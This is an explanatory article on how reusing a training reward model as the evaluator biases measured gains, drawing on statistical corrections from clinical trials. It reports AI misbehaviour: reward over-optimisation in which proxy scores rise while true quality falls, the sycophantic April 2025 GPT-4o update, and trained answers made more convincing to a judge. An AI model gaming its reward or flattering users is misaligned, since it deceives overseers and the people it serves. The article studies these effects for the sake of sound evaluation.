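# Differential measurement error when training targets the reward model used for evaluation

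## Using a reward model to measure a training change

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the outputs of another model. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a score that is used in place of a person's or an expert's judgement. Developers train language models to raise this score. They also often use it as evidence that the training worked, by scoring outputs from before and after training and reporting the difference.

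Reward models make errors. Statisticians call such error non-differential when it affects outputs of equal quality in the same way, whichever group they come from, and differential when it does not. The distinction matters when the same reward model is used for both training and evaluation, because training pushes outputs towards whatever the model rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. The reported gain may then combine real improvement with exploited error. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in medical images, calls this risk "circular evaluation".

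### How developers fit a reward model

Most reward models come from comparisons. An annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. People find this much easier than assigning a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The usual way to turn the marks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that

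P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. To fit the scores, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

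Real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the reward model then gives the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to those preferences, with closeness averaged over the pairs compared in the data. The model's scores for outputs unlike any in the data are extrapolations.

A language model prompted to grade responses, or to choose between two of them, does the same job, and the term "reward model" covers it from here on. In a sense, older automatic metrics do this job too. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that researchers once trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored highly. Later metrics compared meanings, and at least one of them, BLEURT, began as an evaluation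 metric before researchers tried it as a reward. People who build reward models and people who build metrics both want a function that grades generated content. Gehrmann complains that the two groups now rarely read each other's work, with citations between the fields making up fewer than 10% of the total.

### Two ways to optimise against a score

A policy π is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The reference policy π₀ is the model before the change. Starting from π₀, developers commonly raise scores in two ways.

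In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses from π₀, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the weights unchanged but produces a new policy, π. The distance between π and π₀ is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over π's responses. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for n = 4 and about 6 for n = 1,000.

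Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

with β setting the price of departure. For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while holding their sum at one, gives

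π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through the proof. With β = 1, a response that scores 2 points above another sees its odds against that other response multiplied by e², roughly 7.4. As β grows the policy stays near π₀, and as β shrinks the probability piles up on the top-scoring responses. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, since nobody can list every possible response.

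The formula does not include true quality. A response becomes more probable because of its score, whether the score is right or wrong, so optimisation can shift the average error.

### The comparison as a two-arm trial

The natural way to measure the effect of a training change is a trial with two arms. The reference arm (A = 0) is the model before the change, and the trained arm (A = 1) is the model after it. Both answer the same prompts, so differences between prompts cannot be mistaken for an effect of training. The design also works when both arms have been trained. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes pairs of runs that differed only in the final layer of the reward model and shared the same starting weights, prompts, penalty and schedule. A separate language model then graded the results on 100 held-out prompts.

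Let V be the true quality of an output: whatever the evaluation is meant to measure, such as a careful expert's judgement. Let R be the reward model's score, and let e = R − V be its error. Then R = V + e for every output, and averaging within each arm gives

E[R | A = 1] = E[V | A = 1] + E[e | A = 1]
E[R | A = 0] = E[V | A = 0] + E[e | A = 0].

Subtract the lower line from the upper:

**measured effect = true effect + (mean error in the trained arm − mean error in the reference arm).**

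Differential bias is the difference between the reward model's average error on the trained model's outputs and its average error on the reference model's outputs. In an invented example on a ten-point scale, the reference model's outputs have an average true quality of 5.5 and an average score of 6.0, while the trained model's outputs have an average true quality of 6.0 and an average score of 7.2. The developer reports a gain of 1.2, but the true gain is 0.5. The other 0.7 is differential bias, because the average error grew from 0.5 to 1.2. If the average error had been the same for both models, whether 0.5 or 3, the reported gain would have been correct.

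The identity is arithmetic and holds whatever the shape of the errors, but it does not account for sampling variation. With finitely many prompts, the measured effect will vary by chance. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives the appropriate standard error for paired policies: the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Adding prompts shrinks this standard error but not the bracketed term, so a large evaluation can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

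Estimating the bracket requires knowing V for at least some outputs. A gold label is a trusted but expensive measurement of an output's true quality, made without the reward model. Gao and colleagues note that estimating preference probabilities precisely takes many human labels, and even more when the effects are small. They therefore built a simulation in which a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. In this simulation V is known for every output because it is defined as the large model's score, regardless of how well that score matches human judgment.

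The real V is easy to measure when questions have an answer key, since V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses such questions with a judge whose score is a probability that the answer is correct, so R and V share a scale. It checks all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced during each training run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat throughout training. A flat gap means that the bracket is close to zero, so in those runs the rise in reward was a fair measure of the rise in accuracy. This result is encouraging, but developers lack answer keys for the tasks where they most need a reward model.

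### Scores without a unit or a zero

The identity subtracts V from R, which makes sense only if the two share a scale, and raw reward scores do not provide one. Adding any constant c(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves every difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) unchanged, and therefore the Bradley–Terry probabilities too. The zero is thus arbitrary for each prompt separately, and no amount of comparison data can determine it. The unit is only slightly better defined. It is nominally the log-odds of an annotator's preference, but this depends on how consistently annotators choose as well as on how much better one response is than the other. Other kinds of reward model have their own scales. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six video reward models after converting their ranges to a common 1-to-5 scale and found that most still bunched their scores in a narrow band or scored clearly above or below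 the human ratings.

The lack of a fixed zero in reward model scores does not affect a comparison between two arms that answer the same prompts. If R is replaced with R + c(x), the average of c(x) is the same in both arms and drops out of the difference. It would not drop out if the arms answered different prompts, nor does it when someone picks the best responses from a pool that spans many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score an estimate of the prompt's average score. This did not change the ranking within any prompt, but when they kept the top 30% of one pool, it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses, depending on the reward model. The cancellation covers only offsets that depend on the prompt alone. A bonus for long answers depends on the response, so it would not cancel if the trained model wrote longer answers.

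Comparing two arms does not cancel a difference in units between the score and quality. Suppose the score is a perfect linear function of quality, R = a + bV. The constant a cancels, but the measured effect is b times the true effect, so the bracket in the identity equals (b − 1) times the true effect. With b = 0.5, a reward model that ranks every output correctly would appear to miss half the gain, only because its units differ from those of V. The evaluator should therefore convert scores to the scale of V before calling any remaining discrepancy "error", and should use the same conversion for both arms, since separate conversions could absorb the difference being measured.

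Researchers who compare a proxy with a gold model explicitly set a zero point and a scale for the scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxies against a validation set. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They measured gains from each prompt's average at n = 1 and divided them by one fixed standard deviation of the gold scores.

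### What new prompts can and cannot reveal

Developers who worry that a gain is illusory often test on prompts that were not used in training. This is a sound way to check for overfitting, in which the model has learned particulars of its training prompts and does less well on others. It does not guard against over-optimisation, in which the model scores higher even on new prompts but the score no longer tracks quality. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback attributes this problem to the metric rather than to poor generalisation.

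The two can be pulled apart by adding and subtracting the same terms:

score gain on training prompts = true gain on new prompts
+ (score gain on new prompts − true gain on new prompts)
+ (score gain on training prompts − score gain on new prompts).

Switching to new prompts removes the overfitting in the last line but not the differential bias in the line above it, because the same reward model is still used for scoring.

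Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw quality fall on prompts kept apart from training. They trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges and tracked progress with Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. In one run, the policy's rating by a larger gold judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by training step 460. The policy's training judge also rated it, but on a separate scale, so only the directions of the two ratings can be compared. The gold judge is itself a learned model that agreed with 79% of the reader votes on held-out human stories, but nobody established how well it tracks readers on the policies' own output. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, where the gold score is true quality by construction, the proxy's score kept climbing after the gold score began to fall, so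 a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

Fresh scores protect against even fewer errors. When a judge's grades vary slightly between runs, best-of-n selection tends to favour candidates that got lucky grades. If two equally good responses receive grades with independent normal noise of standard deviation s, the higher grade exceeds the true mean by 0.56s on average, so reporting it shows a gain that isn't real. Shah and Li remove this bias by using some grades to choose the winner and others to evaluate it. As they acknowledge, the judge's average grade can still disagree with human preference, and a mistake that recurs on every run will also appear in the held-back grades.

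Even testing with new users may not be enough. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and endorsed nearly anything they told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in a live comparison preferred the new version. That comparison used new people and new prompts, but it measured users' approval, which is close to what the thumbs ratings had measured. Expert testers did remark that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy that could check this.

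## Non-differential error: what it does to a measured effect and how to correct it

A reward model's error is non-differential when outputs of equal quality receive the same spread of scores, whichever model wrote them. In symbols, for every quality v and every score r,

P(R ≤ r | V = v, A = 1) = P(R ≤ r | V = v, A = 0).

van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give essentially this definition for errors in a medical outcome.

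Under non-differential error, outputs of the same true quality get the same average score in both arms, though the average error over all outputs can differ between the arms. Let m(v) be this shared average score at true quality v. Each arm's average score is then the average of m(V) over its own outputs. If training left the distribution of quality unchanged, the two averages are equal and the measured effect is correctly zero. If training did change quality, the measured effect can be too large or too small, depending on the shape of m.

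### Classical error

In the simplest case, m(v) = v and the score is R = V + e, where the error e averages zero and is unrelated to both quality and arm. Statisticians call this classical error. Because the error averages zero in each arm, the difference in mean scores is an unbiased estimate of the true effect.

The cost is precision. Let σ² be the variance of true quality within an arm and τ² the variance of the error. With N outputs split equally between the arms, the variance of the difference in means is 4(σ² + τ²)/N, where perfect measurement would give 4σ²/N. The ratio of the two is the reliability,

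ρ = σ² / (σ² + τ²),

and an evaluation with noisy scores needs N/ρ outputs to match the precision of N perfect measurements. With a reliability of 0.64, a comparison that would have taken 1,000 outputs takes about 1,560. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, give this formula as the standard remedy. In their simulations of an iron-supplement trial, classical error left the average estimate alone but raised the share of missed effects from 20% to 38%.

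When both arms answer the same prompts, the relevant reliability is that of the difference between the two responses' scores, which can be much lower than that of a single score. Suppose that 70% of the variance in quality comes from the prompt and 30% from the response, and that the errors are independent, with a variance a quarter as large as that of quality. A single score then has a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes the prompt variance and doubles both the response variance and the error variance, so the difference has a reliability of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The evaluator therefore needs about 1.8 times as many prompts as with perfect measurement, rather than the 1.25 times implied by the reliability of a single score.

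If the noise is larger in one arm, the error is not strictly non-differential, but Nab and colleagues show that it does not bias the difference in means. It only invalidates standard errors that assume equal variances. Standard errors calculated from the standard deviation of per-prompt differences do not require that assumption.

Classical error does bias a standardised effect, meaning the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Reward scores have no natural unit, so this is a tempting way to report them. If the true difference is Δ, the true standardised effect is Δ/σ, while the scores give

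Δ / √(σ² + τ²) = (Δ/σ) × √ρ.

A reliability (ρ) of 0.64 shrinks a standardised effect of 0.50 to 0.40, and collecting more outputs does not reduce this bias. Dividing the measured effect by √ρ corrects for it.

That requires a trustworthy value of ρ. *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable* (Keogh, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) defines reliability as the correlation between repeated dietary reports by the same person. This definition does not work for a reward model that gives an output the same score every time, because its repeat correlation is 1 however inaccurate its scores are. The evaluator needs some gold labels to estimate the squared correlation between score and true quality within an arm.

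### Where random error does attenuate

One of van Smeden and colleagues' five myths about measurement error is that random error always pulls an estimated effect towards zero. They trace this idea, which many researchers believe, to a formula that Charles Spearman derived for correlations in 1904.

The belief is right about noise in an explanatory variable. Suppose a developer wants to know how much expert ratings rise for each extra point of reward, and fits a line that predicts V from R. With R = V + e the true relationship has a slope of 1, but the fitted slope is

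cov(V, R) / var(R) = σ² / (σ² + τ²) = ρ.

When ratings are regressed on noisy scores, the noise spreads out the scores without changing the ratings, so the fitted line flattens. In a two-arm comparison, the explanatory variable is the arm, which the developer knows exactly, and only the outcome is noisy. The raw difference in scores is therefore right on average, and dividing it by ρ to correct for attenuation inflates it.

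Even when non-differential error does attenuate an effect, it does so on average over many repetitions. A single noisy evaluation can still overestimate the effect by a lot, and van Smeden and colleagues warn that keeping only the statistically significant results tends to produce overestimates. A team that tries twenty training changes, scores them all with a noisy judge and reports only the significant gains will exaggerate those gains, even if each individual comparison was unbiased.

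### Systematic error and the slope

Now add noise to the linear score of the previous section, so that R = a + bV + e, with the same a and b in both arms. The measured effect is still bΔ, and the correction is

estimated true effect = measured effect / b.

A slope cannot create an effect where there is none, since b × 0 = 0, and Nab and colleagues confirm that the usual test for a difference keeps its false-alarm rate. A standardised effect can be corrected without knowing the slope, because dividing bΔ by the standard deviation of the scores, √(b²σ² + τ²), again gives the true standardised effect times √ρ, where ρ is now b²σ²/(b²σ² + τ²).

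To estimate b, the evaluator collects gold labels for a sample of outputs and fits a line that predicts the score from the label. Fitting the reverse line, which predicts quality from the score, and then comparing predicted quality between the arms would underestimate the effect. The noisy score would be the explanatory variable, which attenuates the slope to ρ/b, and multiplying the measured effect bΔ by that slope gives ρΔ instead of Δ.

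It comes back in another way if the gold labels are themselves noisy. Experts disagree, and a line fitted to noisy labels is too shallow, so dividing by its slope overcorrects. Keogh and colleagues avoid this by taking two independent trusted measurements, M₁ and M₂, of each person in a subsample. With M̄ as their average, the slope estimate for non-differential error is

b = cov(R, M̄) / cov(M₁, M₂).

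Because the errors in M₁ and M₂ are independent, the covariance on the bottom contains only the variance of true quality.

If average score does not rise in a straight line with true quality, non-differential error can reverse the sign of a measured effect as well as change its size. For example, a judge might score accurately up to 8 out of 10 and give an 8 to everything better. Suppose the reference model always produces outputs of quality 7, while the trained model produces 5 half the time and 10 the other half, for a true average of 7.5. The trained model's average score is (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5, so a true gain of 0.5 appears as a loss of 0.5. Rescaling by a single slope cannot correct this. The error cannot reverse the sign if m never decreases and the trained model's quality is at least as high as the reference model's at every percentile.

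### Pass/fail judges and the Rogan–Gladen formula

Many judges only decide whether an answer is correct. Let V and R be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Non-differential error means that q₁ and q₀ are the same in both arms.

If an arm's true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a fraction q₁ of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones. The judged pass rate is therefore

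p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Subtracting the reference arm's p from the trained arm's removes the constant:

measured difference = J × true difference, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

This is systematic error with slope J, where J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Random mistakes therefore attenuate a measured effect on a pass/fail outcome, though not on a continuous one. The judge can only err by scoring a correct answer too low or an incorrect one too high, which brings the two groups' average scores closer together.

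Solving the equation for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their settings, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so J = 0.6. Suppose training raises the true pass rate from 0.50 to 0.60.

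| | True pass rate | Judged pass rate | After Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50 |
| Trained arm | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.66 | (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The judge overstates the pass rate in both arms but understates the gain. With these error rates, it overstates any true pass rate below 0.75 and understates any above, as Lee and colleagues point out. Its average error falls from 0.10 in the reference arm to 0.06 in the trained arm, so the differential bias is −0.04 even though the judge has the same error rates in both arms. More generally, equal error rates produce unequal average error whenever the true pass rates differ (Crayton, 2026, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*).

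A developer who only wants to rank several training changes may not need to correct for a shared J. According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge with the same accuracy in both arms and across all changes rescales every effect by the same constant, and dividing by that constant restores the true scale.

The formula extends to judges that award one of k grades. A k × k table giving the probability of each judged grade for each true grade replaces q₁ and q₀, and inverting the table replaces the division. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose grades shifted towards the middle of a six-point scale for reviewing papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 had a true grade of "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to about 312, and the corrected estimate was about 265. Each extra grade adds probabilities to estimate, so rare grades need many labels or must be merged with others.

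### What the corrections cost

In practice the evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from gold labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected pass rate. With n judged outputs, m₁ gold-labelled correct answers and m₀ gold-labelled incorrect ones, it is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

Because of the division by J², a weaker judge requires more labels to reach the same precision. In the example above, even with 100 labels of each kind and unlimited judged outputs, the reference arm's pass rate is still uncertain by about ±0.09.

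The estimated difference between the arms is much more precise if both arms share the same q₁ and q₀. It equals the measured difference divided by J, so an error in J changes it only in proportion. The same 200 labels give 0.10 ± 0.02, whereas using 200 labels to compare the arms directly, with 100 outputs from each arm and no judge, would give roughly ±0.14. This improvement comes from assuming that the arms share the same error rates. If the evaluator instead estimates q₁ and q₀ separately for each arm, even 400 labels give about ±0.12.

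Crayton encountered this problem in a study of how often models made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer measured one difference between prompts as 11.3 points. Correcting each prompt condition's scores with its own error rates, estimated from 48 responses per condition, reduced the estimate to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Lee and colleagues tested the shared correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They took the votes as truth, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a tenth of the votes. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models tested. The 95% intervals covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark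 was accurate enough to improve on estimating a win rate from the human labels alone. By their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 85% on both to do so when the true rate is near one half.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds Rogan–Gladen valid but less precise than methods that use the same labels to estimate the average gap between label and verdict and add it back to the judged rate, especially when J is small. However, Rogan–Gladen remains valid when the pass rate differs between the labelled sample and the outputs under evaluation, provided that q₁ and q₀ stay fixed. Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 0.5 in the evaluated outputs and varied the labelled sample's rate from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse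 labels collected before training, since training is supposed to change the pass rate.

### A trial that tested the assumption

Every correction so far assumes the error is the same in both arms. A randomised trial can test this assumption if some participants also provide trustworthy measurements. Rogers, Midthune and colleagues (2025) tested it with breast cancer survivors in *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial*. The trial randomly assigned women to usual care or to a three-month programme that encouraged exercise. The women wore an accelerometer on the hip at the start and after 3, 6 and 12 months. The analysis covered 290 women, 148 of them in the programme.

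The researchers had something close to a gold label for 82 of the women. They measured these women's total energy use over ten days by having them drink water with traceable isotopes, and measured their resting metabolism from their breath. Subtracting resting use and an allowance for digestion from the total gives a nearly unbiased but noisy measure of the energy spent on activity.

The accelerometer understated real differences. In standardised units, a true change of 1 moved the reading by only 0.568. At three months, the programme's effect was 48 kilocalories a day before correction and 77 after. The slope of 0.568 applies to the transformed measurements used in the model, where the two effects were 0.280 and 0.490. The accelerometer also reduced precision. The correlation between true and measured change was also 0.568, so a trial relying on the accelerometer needs about three times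 (1/0.568²) as many participants as one with perfect measurement.

To look for differential error, Rogers and colleagues fitted the relationship between reading and true activity separately in each arm. Separate lines described the data no better than a common one (p = 0.86). They also checked whether fitness or body mass could cause differential error. Either could do so only if the programme changed it and it altered the reading at a given level of true activity. The programme did change fitness at 6 and 12 months, but there was no clear sign that fitness altered the reading (p = 0.135). For body mass, neither effect was statistically significant.

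The paper's title states that the error "was nondifferential", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. With noisy reference measurements from 82 women, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the small sample may also have hidden an influence of fitness, a limitation noted in the paper. The isotope measurements on their own showed no significant effect of the programme at any point, so the corrected figure of 77 depends heavily on the assumption of a common line. In a larger trial of a low-sodium diet, Keogh and colleagues analysed the 751 of 975 randomised participants who had complete measurements, and found evidence that people misreported their intake differently in the two arms (p = 0.022).

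### Which training changes could qualify

A reward model's error can be differential even when the model isn't told which arm an output came from. The score depends on the whole text, so anything that training changed in the text can alter the score even when quality is the same. Van Smeden and colleagues make the equivalent point about measuring an exposure without knowing the patient's outcome.

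A feature of the outputs, such as length, makes the error differential only if training changes the feature and the feature affects the score when quality is held fixed. Rogers and colleagues checked both links. The first is easy to examine, because comparing the length, formatting or tone of the two arms requires no gold labels. Error is therefore most likely to be non-differential when a change affects whether answers are right and little else, as when a calculator tool is repaired and the judge model sees only the final answer. It is unlikely to be non-differential after a change of writing style or a switch to a different base model.

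Two findings suggest that judges' errors depend on which model wrote the text. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite a set of deliberately flawed answers by GPT-4o, keeping the questions, the correct answers and the types of flaw the same. The accuracy of seven judges changed by 17.8 points on average, although an automatic check rated the flaws in both sets as equally subtle. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Two checkpoints of one model are surely more alike than GPT-4o and Claude, so the error could still be non-differential for a small training change, but these results make that unsafe to assume.

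A training change can also make the corrections wrong even when the judge is equally accurate for both models on every task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) distinguishes error rates that match between versions on each task from error rates that match overall. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of correct solutions to easy tasks and 70% of correct solutions to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. The reference model solves 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the trained model solves 50 of each. The judge's overall sensitivity is then 91% for the reference model and 82.5% for the trained one, so a single q₁ is wrong for at least one of them. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to easy and hard tasks fixes this here, if the evaluator knows which tasks are which.

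Training against the reward model used for evaluation is the hardest case to defend. It can turn out well, as it did in the runs in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, but finding that out required an answer key.

The direct check is to gold-label outputs from both arms and compare the scorer's error in each. A single accuracy figure for the pooled sample is not enough. In Crayton's audit of 288 responses, the scorer had a high pooled F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one prompt condition to 33.3% in another, taking a second language model's labels as the reference. A statistical test did not reject equal rates (p = 0.11), mostly because there were so few responses. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% takes 292 truly negative responses in each arm.

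A non-significant test is therefore weak support. It is more informative to estimate the difference in average error, after converting scores to the scale of V, and check whether its confidence interval is narrow compared with the claimed gain. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, estimating that difference to within about 0.28 points takes 100 gold labels per arm, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 770. If quality itself has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing the gold labels directly, without the reward model, would take four times as many labels for the same precision.

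## Differential error: when the instrument treats the two models differently

A reward model's error is differential when the distribution of scores at a given quality depends on which model wrote the output. Keogh and colleagues point out that statisticians traditionally used the term for errors in an explanatory variable that depend on the outcome, as when sick people remember past exposures better than healthy people do. Here the error is in the outcome and depends on which model is being scored. Error can be differential even when neither model was trained against the reward model, a risk that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises for model comparisons in general.

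### The gap between two scoring lines

The linear score of the previous section, R = a + bV + e, had the same intercept and slope in both arms. Now let each arm have its own:

reference arm: R = a₀ + b₀V + e
trained arm: R = a₁ + b₁V + e,

where e averages zero at every level of quality. Write μ₀ for the reference arm's mean true quality and Δ for the true effect, so that the trained arm's mean is μ₀ + Δ. The average scores are a₀ + b₀μ₀ and a₁ + b₁(μ₀ + Δ), and subtracting one from the other gives

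**measured effect = (a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)μ₀ + b₁Δ.**

Nab and colleagues derive this formula for clinical trials. Only the b₁Δ term depends on the true effect. The rest is the vertical gap between the two scoring lines at quality μ₀, which is the extra score an output of ordinary quality earns because the trained model wrote it.

A modest gap can create a false effect, or hide or reverse a real one. Suppose the reference arm's mean quality is 6 on a ten-point scale, both intercepts are zero, and the reward model scores the reference arm accurately (b₀ = 1).

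| Trained arm's slope b₁ | True effect | Gap at quality 6 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.67 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.50 | −0.6 | −0.15 |

A slope difference of only 0.1 causes this much error because the formula multiplies it by μ₀, and the true effect is usually a small fraction of μ₀. How the gap divides between intercepts and slopes depends on where the quality scale has its zero. If the evaluator measures quality from μ₀, the slope term vanishes and the entire gap appears as a difference in intercepts. The same reasoning applies when the scoring lines are curved, except that the gap is then an average over the reference arm's outputs.

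### A 5% error in one arm of a haemoglobin trial

Nab and colleagues start from a real trial that gave 430 pregnant women either a daily low-dose iron supplement or a placebo. At delivery, haemoglobin was 6.9 grams per litre higher on average in the iron group. The researchers treated this difference as the true effect and simulated 50,000 smaller trials with 54 patients in each arm. Even with accurate measurements, trials of that size fail to detect the effect about 20% of the time. They then added errors that might arise if staff took capillary blood, which gives less accurate readings than blood from a vein.

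| Error in the simulated measurements | Average measured effect | False positives when iron does nothing | Missed effects when the true effect is 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 5% | 20% |
| Classical: random noise in both arms | 6.9 | 5% | 38% |
| Systematic: noise, and readings 5% too high in both arms | 7.2 | 5% | 37% |
| Differential: noise in both arms, readings 5% too high in the iron arm only | 13.3 | 48% | 0.1% |

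The formula accounts for the last row. Mean haemoglobin in the placebo arm is about 120, so the gap is 0.05 × 120 = 6.0. Adding 1.05 × 6.9 = 7.2 gives 13.2, close to the simulated 13.3. The 5% error nearly doubles the estimated effect when only one arm has it, but barely changes the estimate when both arms share it.

Differential error also makes the trial look very powerful, since it almost never misses the effect. But when iron does nothing, the gap of 6.0 remains. In a trial this small, that gap equals about 1.9 standard errors, so almost half the trials of a useless supplement reach significance. In a larger trial, with around 215 patients in each arm as in the real one, the standard error would halve and the false-positive rate would rise to about 97%.

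Using a less noisy instrument doesn't help either. In a second set of simulations, with 400 patients, the researchers kept the 5% error in one arm and varied the noise. The average bias was 92% at every noise level. Less noise narrowed the naive 95% confidence intervals but left them centered around the wrong value, so they contained the true effect 41% of the time with the noisiest measurements, 7% with intermediate ones and 0.7% with the most precise.

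An evaluator who knows each arm's line can correct the comparison by converting each arm's mean score back to the quality scale as (mean score − a)/b, using that arm's own a and b, and then subtracting. Estimating the lines takes trusted measurements from both arms. When true haemoglobin explained 80% of the variance in the readings, trusted measurements from 30 patients reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated effect from 6.5 to 2.9. When it explained only 20%, the corrected estimate was far worse than the uncorrected one at every sample size tested, up to 50 patients, because dividing by a slope estimated near zero can make the result extremely large.

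### A gain from nothing on a pass/fail test

The judge from Lee and colleagues in the previous section passed 90% of correct answers and failed 70% of incorrect ones. Suppose training leaves the true pass rate at 0.50 but makes the model's incorrect answers more convincing, so that the judge fails only 50% of them.

| | True pass rate | Judged pass rate | Rogan–Gladen, reference arm's error rates for both | Rogan–Gladen, each arm's own error rates |
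|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained arm | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70 | (0.70 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.67 | (0.70 − 0.50)/0.4 = 0.50 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |

The judged pass rate rises by 0.10 although the true pass rate does not change. Correcting with the reference arm's error rates increases the false gain to about 0.17, because it divides by J = 0.6 as if judge error had shrunk a real gain. With 1,000 answers per arm, the 95% interval for the uncorrected difference runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. With 100,000, it runs from 0.096 to 0.104. The verdicts alone are not enough to detect the mistake, because a true rise from 0.50 to 0.67 with unchanged error rates would produce the same judged pass rates.

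*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives the general formula. With J for the judge's value in the reference arm and θ₁ for the trained arm's true pass rate,

measured difference = J × true difference + (change in sensitivity) × θ₁ − (change in specificity) × (1 − θ₁).

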